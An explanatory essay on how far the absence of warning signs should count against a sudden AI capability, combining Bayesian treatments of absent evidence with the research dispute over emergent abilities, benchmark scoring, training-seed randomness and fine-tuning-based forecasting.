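# How much the absence of warning signs should count against sudden AI capabilities

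## What a missing warning sign can and cannot show

A warning sign, or precursor, is something measurable that tends to appear before an event. Small tremors come before some earthquakes, and abnormal cells before many cancers. In arguments about AI, the event is usually a new capability, such as doing AI research without human help, and people look for partial successes, rising test scores or weaker forms of the same ability in earlier systems. People who doubt that a dangerous capability is close often point out that nobody has seen these signs. Those who are worried reply that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", or that the capability could arrive abruptly, with little or no warning.

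The geologist Thomas Sheppard printed the slogan in 1895, in a dispute over whether glaciers had carried foreign boulders to England, and credited it to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. He wrote that if the sea had once covered the land, it should have left traces all over the country, and geologists had found hardly any. The two positions don't really conflict, because missing traces count for a lot when a search would very probably have found them and for very little when it wouldn't. The hard part is working out which case applies.

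A null observation requires a search or test that found no sign of its target, so not having looked doesn't count as one.

### Nearness and smoothness

People often treat two questions as one. The first is whether finding no warning signs counts against a capability being near. The second is whether a smooth record so far counts against jumps later.

Suppose a laboratory gives each of its models a month-long scientific project, and every model fails. Those failures are evidence about how soon models will be able to do such projects. Suppose the laboratory also plots its models' average scores on a few hundred tests against the computing power used to train them, and gets a smooth curve. The curve is evidence about whether progress comes in jumps, but it isn't evidence that success on the month-long project is further away. If anything, a smooth curve heading towards success is a reason to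 expect success soon.

If AI capabilities grow gradually, one that is near should already be visible in some weaker form, so a search that finds nothing is strong evidence that it is not near. If capabilities can appear abruptly, the same search may provide almost no evidence. People who argue that a capability is not near because there is no sign of it are therefore assuming gradual growth, usually without saying so.

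A capability is discontinuous, or abrupt, when it goes from absent to strong between two neighbouring observations on a given measure. The label is meaningless unless we specify the measure, the axis of change (model size, training steps or calendar time) and the spacing of the observations.

If a success rate climbs from 5% to 95% while the computing power used in training grows tenfold, a laboratory that trains a new model at every doubling will catch the climb at three or four points. A laboratory whose models are a hundredfold apart in computing power has an even chance of missing the climb, and would then report a jump. The same climb might take a year if computing power grows tenfold in a year, or a few weeks if a developer with idle hardware starts a bigger run. The measure matters too, since a pass-or-fail score can jump while the number of completed steps rises gradually. Someone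 who wants a warning needs to know the lead time, meaning the interval between the first detectable sign and the event, and how it compares with the time between tests.

### Why silence has to count for something

Bayes' rule describes how an observation should change the probability of a hypothesis. It is easiest to use in terms of odds. Call the hypothesis "near", meaning that the capability will arrive within, say, two years. Then:

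odds of near after a null = odds of near before × P(null | near) / P(null | not near)

P(null | near) is the probability of a null observation if the capability is near. The initial odds come from the prior, the probability one gives the hypothesis before looking. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. Someone who starts at 25% has odds of 1 to 3. If a search would miss the signs of a near capability half the time, and would always find nothing when no capability is near, the ratio is one half. Finding nothing then lowers the odds to 1 to 6, or about 14%.

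The ratio must be below one whenever a sign is more likely if the capability is near than if it is not. Under each hypothesis the search either finds a sign or doesn't, so the two probabilities add up to one, and raising the chance of a sign lowers the chance of a null. Michael Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls it the "risk principle" that an experiment that could confirm a hypothesis must also be able to disconfirm it. So an observer who would be alarmed by a sign should be at least slightly reassured when none turns up. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the stock examples of this argument, which logic textbooks list as a fallacy, are "not unsound but simply weak".

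How reassured? The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, describes a balance that any set of consistent beliefs has to satisfy. The probability one expects to hold after looking, averaged over everything one might see, has to equal the probability one holds now:

P(near) = P(near | sign) × P(sign) + P(near | null) × P(null)

Suppose an observer puts "near" at 10% and would raise that to 80% on seeing a certain sign. If the observer gives the sign a 5% chance of appearing, not seeing it must lower the probability to about 6.3%. If the sign has only a 1% chance, not seeing it lowers the probability to about 9.3%. The worriers are therefore right that the absence of a rare sign is weak evidence, even when its appearance would be strong evidence. But its absence must still lower the probability at least slightly.

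The expected change in a probability must be zero, but a rise can still be more likely than a fall. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of a boat on a river, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is none, a notice one mile ahead will say so. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, so the current risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that the boat will pass no notice and the risk will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that the notice will appear and the risk will fall to zero. The passenger can therefore predict that the risk will probably rise slightly, even though the average across both outcomes is still 8%.

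In the river example, the lack of a notice is bad news because the notice would have indicated safety. Something similar could be true of AI. If someone expected progress to stall and would have been reassured by a stall, each year without one should worry them a little more. Carlsmith also mentions a worrier who would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort, and objects that evidence doesn't work that way. If a frightening test result would have been evidence for concern, an unremarkable one is some evidence against it.

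By the same balance, as Carlsmith points out, nobody should think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that their probability will ever grow tenfold. An observer might put the probability of a capability at 2% because no sign has appeared, but think that a sign that would raise it to 20% is fairly likely to appear next year. That 2% is too low, because it should already account for the chance that the sign will appear.

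### Missing fossils

To put a number on how much a missing warning sign should count, someone must first estimate how likely the sign was to appear. The philosopher Elliott Sober's model of missing fossils is one way to think about this, and it applies to AI with few changes.

Biologists may want to know whether two living species descend from a common ancestor. If evolution moves in small steps, common ancestry guarantees that an intermediate form once existed. Under separate ancestry, such a form existed with some probability q. Biologists can use it as evidence only if it left a fossil that someone has found. If the form existed, the probability of this is a, which we assume is the same under both hypotheses. The probability of finding a fossil is then a under common ancestry and qa under separate ancestry, and the probability of finding none is 1 − a or 1 − qa, respectively.

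Put "near" in place of common ancestry and "warning sign" in place of the intermediate form. The detection probability a is now the chance that a search finds a sign if the sign exists, and q is the chance that a sign exists although the event is not near. If near events always leave a sign, a null observation favours "not near" by a factor of

(1 − qa) / (1 − a)

while a find favours "near" by a/(qa), which is just 1/q.

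Sober compares two cases. In the first, the chance of finding a given fossil is 0.9 under common ancestry and 0.1 under separate ancestry. Finding it multiplies the odds of common ancestry by 9, and not finding it multiplies the odds against common ancestry by 0.9/0.1, also 9. In the second, the chances are 0.009 and 0.001. Finding the fossil still multiplies the odds by 9, but not finding it multiplies the odds against by only 0.999/0.991, or about 1.008. It would take nearly 300 independent failures of this second kind to match one from the first case. Yudkowsky makes the same point without the formula in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, where he argues that because fossils rarely form, a gap in the record is very weak evidence against a theory that many other finds support.

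So the slogan is literally false, but in Sober's second case the error is harmless because rounding 1.008 to 1 makes no important difference.

The model does assume gradual change. Sober names chromosome doubling as an exception, in which a new species, typically a plant, can arise within a generation or so and without any intermediate form. For AI this exception is the whole dispute, so the formula needs one more quantity. Let s be the chance that a near event leaves any sign at all in advance. A null then favours "not near" by

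(1 − qa) / (1 − sa)

When s is 1, this is Sober's formula again. When s is one half and q is 0.1, even a perfect search yields a factor of only 1.8. A bigger team and a better test can raise a, but they can't change s. Someone who says "we'd have seen something by now" may mean that the search was good or that sudden capabilities always produce warning signs first. The second claim is much harder to support, and the first doesn't imply it.

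Lead time limits a. If signs become detectable two months before the event and a laboratory tests every six months, at times unrelated to the event, a test will fall inside the warning period for only about a third of near events, so a cannot exceed about one third, however sensitive the test.

### Near and gradual, near and abrupt

Nobody knows whether a given capability would arrive gradually or abruptly, so it is sensible to consider both possibilities. In an example with invented numbers, an observer assigns a probability of 0.2 to the capability being near and arriving gradually, 0.1 to its being near and arriving abruptly, and 0.7 to its not being near. The probability that a search finds no warning sign is 0.2 if the capability is near and gradual, 0.95 if it is near and abrupt, and 0.98 if it is not near. The remaining 0.02 in the last case is the probability of a false alarm, a warning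 sign with no event to follow.

If the search finds nothing, multiplying each prior by the chance of a null result gives 0.04, 0.095 and 0.686, which add up to 0.821. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities. The rows for later null results assume that the searches are independent given the hypothesis, and that they happen close enough together for "near" to mean the same thing in each.

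| Null observations | Near, gradual | Near, abrupt | Not near | Near in total | Abrupt share of near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 30% | 33% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 11.6% | 83.6% | 16.4% | 70% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.7% | 87.2% | 12.8% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 11.5% | 88.3% | 11.7% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 9.5% | nearly 100% |

The first null lowers the probability of "near" from 30% to about 16%, which divides the odds by 2.2. The second divides the odds by 1.35, the third by 1.10, and each later null by about 1.03 (0.98 divided by 0.95). Nearly all the reassurance comes from eliminating the gradual route, so further nulls add little once that route is gone. Seven more nulls after the third lower "near" by about two percentage points.

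If the search had found a sign, the probability of "near" would have risen to 92%. The observer had given that about an 18% chance. The average of the two possible results, weighted by their chances, must equal the starting probability, and 18% of 92 plus 82% of 16 is about 30.

The probability of "near and abrupt" rises from 10% to 11.6% after the first null result. This rise is legitimate because a null result had a 95% chance under that hypothesis, compared with the observer's overall estimate of 82%. The total probability of "near" still falls, and the two changes are easy to confuse.

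Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, argued that a lack of sabotage was a sign that sabotage was coming. In testimony that the website Digital History titles *California Attorney General Earl Warren*, Warren (1942) acknowledged that nobody had seen any sabotage in the state by a "fifth column", meaning secret supporters of the enemy. He called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" because he thought the enemy must have timed the sabotage for a later date, as at Pearl Harbor. This reasoning had serious consequences, as the internment of Japanese Americans went ahead that year. Yudkowsky objects that a fifth column might well lie low, but a state with no fifth column is even more likely to see no sabotage. The lack of sabotage made a patient fifth column more likely relative to an impatient one, but it made the existence of any fifth column less likely, which is the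 opposite of what Warren concluded. An argument that the lack of warning signs shows that an AI capability is about to appear suddenly would have the same flaw.

The example is especially sensitive to how its invented priors divide "near" between abrupt and gradual arrival. If we swap the two priors, so that "near and abrupt" starts at 0.2 and "near and gradual" at 0.1, the first null lowers the probability of "near" from 30% to only about 23%. Two people can therefore agree on what the search found, how good it was and how near the capability seemed beforehand, but still differ on how much the null should count because they disagree about how such capabilities arrive. Evidence about how earlier capabilities arrived might settle that disagreement, but more searches of the same kind won't.

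The independence assumption is also optimistic, so the later rows of the table are, if anything, too reassuring. A test with a blind spot has it on every run, so ten runs of one test provide less evidence than ten different tests.

### What makes a null count

Christopher Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, sets out conditions under which absent evidence is evidence of absence. A trivial one is that the observer must not already be certain of the hypothesis. The important one, which he calls "genuine evidence", is that the sign must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. This condition also explains why a real search is needed. Someone who never looks for bear tracks around the cabin has practically no chance of seeing any, whether or not there is a bear, so the two probabilities are equal and seeing no tracks is not evidence that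 there is no bear. The same is true when a company reports no sign of a capability it has never tested for.

Stephens's other condition is total evidence, which means that the observer has to take all relevant background knowledge into account. Suppose a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin. Clean snow is then equally probable whether or not a bear came by, so an observer who knows about the friend can learn nothing from it. AI developers might similarly keep alarming results to themselves. To the extent that they would, outsiders can learn less from public silence, though developers can still learn from their own null results. Stephens adds in a note that a claim of absent evidence should specify a time period, as in "no bear tracks within the past week". A claim of "no sign of the capability" likewise needs a date and a list of the systems tested.

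He concludes only that a null result makes the hypothesis less likely when the conditions are met. The conditions don't establish how much less likely, or that one should disbelieve the hypothesis all things considered.

Using the total evidence also means considering both sides. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) proved that failing to find a good argument for a claim can count against the claim. Roughly, this holds if one is unsure how many good arguments exist, the claim is more probable the more of them there are, and a larger number would be easier to find. The same theorem applies to the claim's negation, so a person who notices only the missing arguments on one side has what they call "selective epistemic vision". If the lack of any sign that a capability is near is counted, the lack of any sign that progress towards it has stalled should be counted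 too, each weighted by how likely a search was to find such a sign.

Strevens offers a different reading of the slogan, which bears on the weakest point in the argument so far. He suggests that scientists who say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence may mean that it is not *objective* evidence. Everyone agrees that if an intermediate creature never existed, an expedition will not find its fossil. But if the creature did exist, the chance that the expedition missed its fossil depends on where the creature lived, what ate it, which rocks survived and where the team dug, and experts will disagree about each of these. That chance is therefore partly a matter of personal judgement, and so is how much weight to give the failure to find a fossil.

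The same complaint doesn't undermine a positive find, because the detection probability, a, cancels out of Sober's formula for a find. A find is worth 1/q whatever a is, but the value of a null still depends on a. If q is one ninth, two observers who put a at 0.5 and 0.99 agree that a find is worth 9, but they put the value of a null at 1.9 and 89 respectively. Strevens argues that their agreement that the null points towards "not near" is of little use, because without the size of the effect they can't tell whether to conclude that the thing isn't there or that nobody has looked hard enough.

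Strevens presents this as an interpretation of the slogan and does not fully endorse it. Taken strictly, it would mean that a fruitless search is never scientific evidence against the existence of anything unless it covers the whole space, and he grants that this may go too far. It does seem right when nobody has measured the detection probability. But a laboratory can often measure it by training a weak version of an ability into a model, giving the model to testers who don't know about the ability, and counting how often they notice it. This would replace a guess at a with a measurement, though it wouldn't settle s in the extended formula, the probability that a real near capability leaves a sign.

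Geologists have a version of this check. Certain rocks that many of them take as marks of plate tectonics, the movement of the slabs that make up the Earth's crust, are missing from strata older than about a billion years. The rocks may never have formed, or erosion may have destroyed them. The geologist Robert Stern points out that other traces of plate tectonics survive from about 1.8 to 2 billion years ago, and infers that traces from the period between then and a billion years ago would have survived too. A critic can reply that something peculiar to that period destroyed them, but that is a specific claim that researchers can investigate. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Matthew Brewer argues that missing evidence should therefore count as evidence even where researchers had no strong expectation of finding any, because treating it this way gives them a framework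 for testing their background assumptions. This is a good reason to do more research but not to feel safer in the meantime, because having a way to test an assumption doesn't change the likelihood ratio.

### The rule of three

A simple calculation that needs no prior applies to one common kind of null result. Suppose an event has a fixed chance p of happening in each trial, the trials are independent, and the event has not happened in n trials. The chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Rates above about 3/n fit the record poorly because they would produce it less than 5% of the time, while rates up to about 3/n remain plausible at 95% confidence.

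Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated it for surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths and even no complications, and recommended it for samples larger than 30. If none of a hundred patients has a given complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. If none of a thousand does, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

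By this rule, an AI model that has failed a task a hundred times in a row may still have a success rate of 3% per attempt. At that rate, a user who can make a hundred attempts and recognise a success would get at least one about 95% of the time.

The rule also gives a rough answer about smooth records. Suppose thirty successive model releases have each improved on the last without a jump, on some agreed measure. Under the rule, the rate of jumps could still be one in every ten releases, and at that rate there would be about a 65% chance of at least one jump in the next ten. Thirty smooth steps are therefore decent evidence that jumps are not the norm, but poor evidence that the next few years won't contain one.

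The figure 3/n is an upper limit, but people misuse it as a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in later decisions. It argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means stating a prior that reflects what one knows and carrying the full range of uncertainty forward. If one compares only the limits, a new operation with no harm in 100 cases looks ten times as dangerous as an old one with no harm in 1,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism, because the calculation assumes every risk is at its worst value at once. The alternatives, which also require choices, include Laplace's rule of succession, which turns a run of trials without the event into a single probability for the next trial, and priors that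 give some weight to a rate of exactly zero.

The assumption that the trials are alike is a more serious problem for AI. A surgeon can reasonably expect the next patient to resemble the last hundred, but a hundred attempts by one AI model are not trials of its successor. Developers deliberately make each release different from the last, usually in ways that might make a jump more likely. Thirty releases that each cost a million dollars to train could bound the rate of jumps among million-dollar models fairly well, but they would put almost no bound on the chance of a jump in the first billion-dollar model.

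## Benchmark scores that stayed at chance and then rose

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare AI models. A model that knows nothing about the subject scores at chance level, which is 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options and about zero if it has to write out the answer. In the early 2020s, researchers noticed that some scores stayed at chance as language models got bigger and then climbed steeply. Each score at chance came from a real test that found no sign of the ability, and some of the models tested were only one size smaller than a model that had it. We can therefore use the dispute over these "emergent abilities" to examine what a chance-level score proves.

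### Flat, then steep

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. The paper plots scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects such as law and history, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, but models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

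Current models do all of this easily, but one case shows how experts interpreted a failure at the time. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla, a later model from DeepMind, also scored at chance. Google's PaLM, which had the same one-directional design, then rose above chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, five to eight times as many as the two earlier models. A bigger model of the same kind was enough, without a change in design.

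The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which models with 137 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) scored near chance, while a version of PaLM with 62 billion did better. Better training data may explain the difference. Similarly, one team found that training models to follow written instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, but other teams soon got similar behaviour from models with 11 billion and 1.3 billion. So a null result at a given model size partly reflects the training methods of the time, and it becomes weaker evidence as those methods improve.

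### When every step has to be right

The best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), argues that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for getting closer to the correct answer. One gives a point only if the output exactly matches the target, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

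Suppose an answer takes L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is then

P(whole answer right) = p^L

For a ten-step answer, steady progress on the steps looks like this:

| Accuracy per step | Whole answers right | Chance of zero right on a 200-question test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 30% |
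| 0.7 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 11% | almost nil |
| 0.9 | 35% | almost nil |
| 0.99 | 90% | almost nil |

A model that gets 50% of the steps right will usually score zero on the whole test, and a model that gets 30% right will do so 99.9% of the time. A zero is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely from the weaker model as from the stronger one. If the examiners instead mark each of the ten steps in the same 200 answers, they have 2,000 observations. That is enough to measure a per-step accuracy of 50% to within about two percentage points, so they can easily distinguish the two models.

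A model that answers none of 200 questions correctly could have a true success rate of up to 1.5%, by the rule of three. If each answer takes ten steps, that rate corresponds to a per-step accuracy of about 0.66. The model would get about a third of the answers right if its per-step accuracy rose to only 0.9.

The formula probably makes scores of zero look less informative than they are, because steps aren't independent. If a model's mistakes are concentrated in some of its answers, it will get more whole answers right than p^L implies, which makes a score of zero more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but the curves based on it look much like the published ones.

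Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because guessing adds noise. On 200 questions with four options, a model that guesses every time scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. A model that knows 4% of the answers and guesses the rest averages 28%, which is too close to distinguish reliably from pure guessing in one run of the test.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) instead of wrong answers, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest models they tested scored above chance. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, just by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

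Some published figures for three-digit addition fit this account well. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the per-digit accuracies are about 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy therefore rose by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models, and by about 13 points per doubling after that. On this rough calculation, the underlying skill didn't improve faster in the larger models. The score seems to leap from 8% to 80% because it counts only fully correct answers and because nobody had plotted a model in the thirteenfold gap between the two sizes. The 8% score was already a warning sign, since guessing would get almost no answers right.

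Wei's team had anticipated part of this. For six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer and found that it increased with model size even while the scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that this increase didn't explain why the scores then rose, or let anyone predict the model size at which they would.

Discussing the "mirage" result, Schaeffer said that the worry about unpredictable new capabilities could perhaps be put "to bed", according to an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research. The paper is more careful. Its limitations section states that it does not rule out emergent abilities in large language models, and claims only that some of the reported ones appear to come from the analysis.

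A smooth underlying curve is also limited reassurance, because people often care about whether the whole answer is right. A program that is 90% correct may not run, and an attack on a computer network that fails at the ninth of ten steps has still failed. For anyone affected by the outcome, the jump from 0.1% to 35% is real, however smoothly the steps improved. In the terms of the fossil model, the mirage argument suggests that a capability that is close to emerging will usually leave a sign, but that an all-or-nothing test will probably miss it. This makes scores of zero on existing tests less reassuring and is a reason to use better ones.

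### Jumps that remain on finer measures

Scoring doesn't explain every jump, because some remain under measures that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. It used ordinary accuracy and two continuous measures: the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth. All three began to improve only once the pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting ordinary text, had fallen below a certain level.

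One reason is that a multiple-choice score depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how such scores are calculated, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. They started with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it might write next. On one science benchmark, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they considered only the listed options and rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting the result to right-or-wrong marks lowered the correlations further. Scoring the rescaled probabilities with the Brier score instead did not restore the correlations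 lost in rescaling.

For example, suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 1% and the most likely wrong option 2%, while a bigger model gives them 4% and 10%. The probability of the right option has quadrupled, but its share of the two has fallen from 33% to 29%, and the model still picks the wrong one. Someone tracking only the right option's probability would see steady progress and might expect the score to rise soon. To forecast the score, they would also have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options, which is harder.

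A finer measure can often show that something in the model is improving while its benchmark score is still at chance. But it doesn't show when the score will rise, and the measure that best tracks compute isn't the one that determines whether the model answers correctly.

### The luck of a training run

Nearly all these curves have one model at each size. A number called the seed determines the random numbers that set a model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if someone trained the same model hundreds of times and changed only the seed.

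The first experiments used small models and two simple tasks, with 200 random seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting. In the addition task, the models were trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested on numbers with 40. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and the rest had mostly failed. A researcher who picked one run at each size could therefore get a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. As model size increased, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, but the fraction of runs that succeeded rose much more gradually.

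The team replaced right-or-wrong marks with a continuous measure, the model's largest prediction error on any single token of the answer. The two clusters remained, so strict scoring hadn't produced them.

They also found that no run learned the addition task until models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (attention heads let a model combine information from different places in a text), and that most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. Someone who trained one model per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

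Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the team randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Alibaba's openly available Qwen2.5 models. They then trained each model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random restarts per mixture for the half-billion-parameter model. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 80 runs scored close to zero because they had failed to learn the multiple-choice format. With 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The split at 10% also appeared in a continuous measure of error and was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

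These results weaken the inference from a single failed run. Suppose that a fraction f of runs at a given size would learn a skill. One failed run then has probability 1 − f if the size is big enough, and probability 1 if it isn't. The failure favours "this size can't do it" by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

If 90% of runs would succeed, a single failed run gives a factor of 10, which is strong evidence. If 10% would, the factor is only 1.1, and even ten failed runs in a row would give just 2.9. Because f is likely to be small at sizes just above the minimum, a single run is least informative there, where someone looking for the threshold most needs the information.

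Who is asking also matters. A developer with one failed model may want to know whether that model is safe to release, and for that the model's own test results matter. A government may want to know whether anyone will soon have the ability. If twenty developers each train a model of a size at which one run in ten succeeds, there is an 88% chance that at least one will get the ability.

Larger models are also not always more likely to succeed. In the counting task, making the models wider lowered their average score over part of the range because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better. A researcher who saw a larger model fail where a smaller one had succeeded might conclude that the ability had been a fluke, or that scale was harmful, when only the probability of success had changed.

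It is unclear how far this applies to the largest models, because the evidence comes from small models and models with randomised top layers. Some of it suggests that luck soon stops mattering as models get larger. The Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times the size of the one whose scores split into two groups, consistently scored around or above the guessing level on the same 10% mixture. A follow-up, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), used ten complete training runs at each size of Pythia, a family of models built for this kind of study. At the smallest sizes, some runs never learned a simple repetition task. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it, though at different points in training.

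That makes it less likely that a frontier developer will miss an easy skill through bad luck. But ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, and results on a skill that is easy for a model with 160 million parameters are weak evidence about a skill that the largest models can barely learn. Some tasks will always be at the edge of what the newest models can learn, and nobody has trained enough of those models to know how much luck is involved.

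### Fine-tuning as an early test

If a model fails at a task whenever it is prompted, a researcher can try fine-tuning it, which means briefly training it further on examples of the task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning makes abilities appear in weaker models than prompting does, and in still weaker models when more examples are used. They used this pattern to build a forecasting method.

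They described the jump with a simple bent line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is a model's pretraining loss, which falls as models get better. B is the score at chance, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. While L is above E, the score stays flat at B. Once L drops below E, the score climbs with slope A. Fine-tuning on D examples raises E, so that the climb starts earlier, and the team found that a power law in the logarithm of D fitted the shift well:

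E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, estimated k, α and C, and extrapolated the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt. From this they forecast when ordinary prompting would start to work.

The team tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already succeeded. They fitted the curve only to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, all of which scored at or near chance when prompted. They then checked the forecasts against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how far ahead they could forecast the onset, measured in training compute.

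| Benchmark | What it tests | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | school mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

If training compute quadruples every year, a forecast that extends to models trained with four times as much compute gives a year's notice. It may give none if a developer's next model uses ten times the compute of its last. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had predicted scores across a thousandfold range of compute, but only for abilities that models had already started to show.

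The team also tried the method on APPS, a harder benchmark made up of programming problems. The best of Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. Fine-tuning again produced earlier improvement, and the team forecast that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because Meta had not trained a model that large on the same data.

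A failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence that an ability is not near than a failure after prompting. In these experiments, prompting gave essentially the same result whether the ability was two or twenty times the compute away. Fine-tuning gave a usable signal on all four benchmarks at around twice the compute, and on two of them at around four times. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that fine-tuning misses an ability at roughly 17% if it is one doubling of compute away and 50% if it is two doublings away. If false alarms are rare, finding nothing after fine-tuning would divide the odds that the ability is near by about 6 in the first case and 2 in the second.

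Those numbers come from only four benchmarks, and the researchers chose them knowing the scores would rise. The method may do worse on abilities that combine many skills, such as working independently on a long project, because a few hundred examples of such work might not teach a model much. It also doesn't show whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up one that was going to form later. A forecaster can ignore this difference, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to release the current model, because users who can fine-tune the model might get the ability straight away.

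### Which zeros are informative

Later attempts to predict benchmark scores from scale have had mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that a simple linear law relating smaller models' pretraining loss to larger models' scores fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a new task will follow a smooth line. The other 61% of cases weren't necessarily sudden jumps, since some scores are noisy and some get worse with scale.

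*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this work, concludes that careful choice of metrics removes some of the irregularity but not all of it. More encouragingly, it also describes evidence that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss tend to have the same abilities, even when their size or architecture differs. But developers frequently change their training data. When Snell's team compared two series of models that differed only in their training data, one rose above chance on MMLU earlier than the other, even after the team put both on a common scale of loss.

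Researchers have also developed more ways to measure progress that benchmark scores don't show. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes several. PassUntil lets a model keep trying until it succeeds, so that a success rate of one in 10,000 can be distinguished from zero. The rBridge method measures how well a small model predicts the correct answer, and uses a much stronger model's written reasoning to decide which tokens matter most. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) instead looks for signs inside the network during a single training run.

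The sceptics in the original dispute were right that many published jumps had measurable progress underneath, so people could have had a warning if they had looked at steps, probabilities or larger samples. Their opponents were also right that some jumps remain on continuous measures, and that knowing a model is improving underneath isn't enough to predict when it will start to succeed. Neither side's case supports relying on a score of zero alone.

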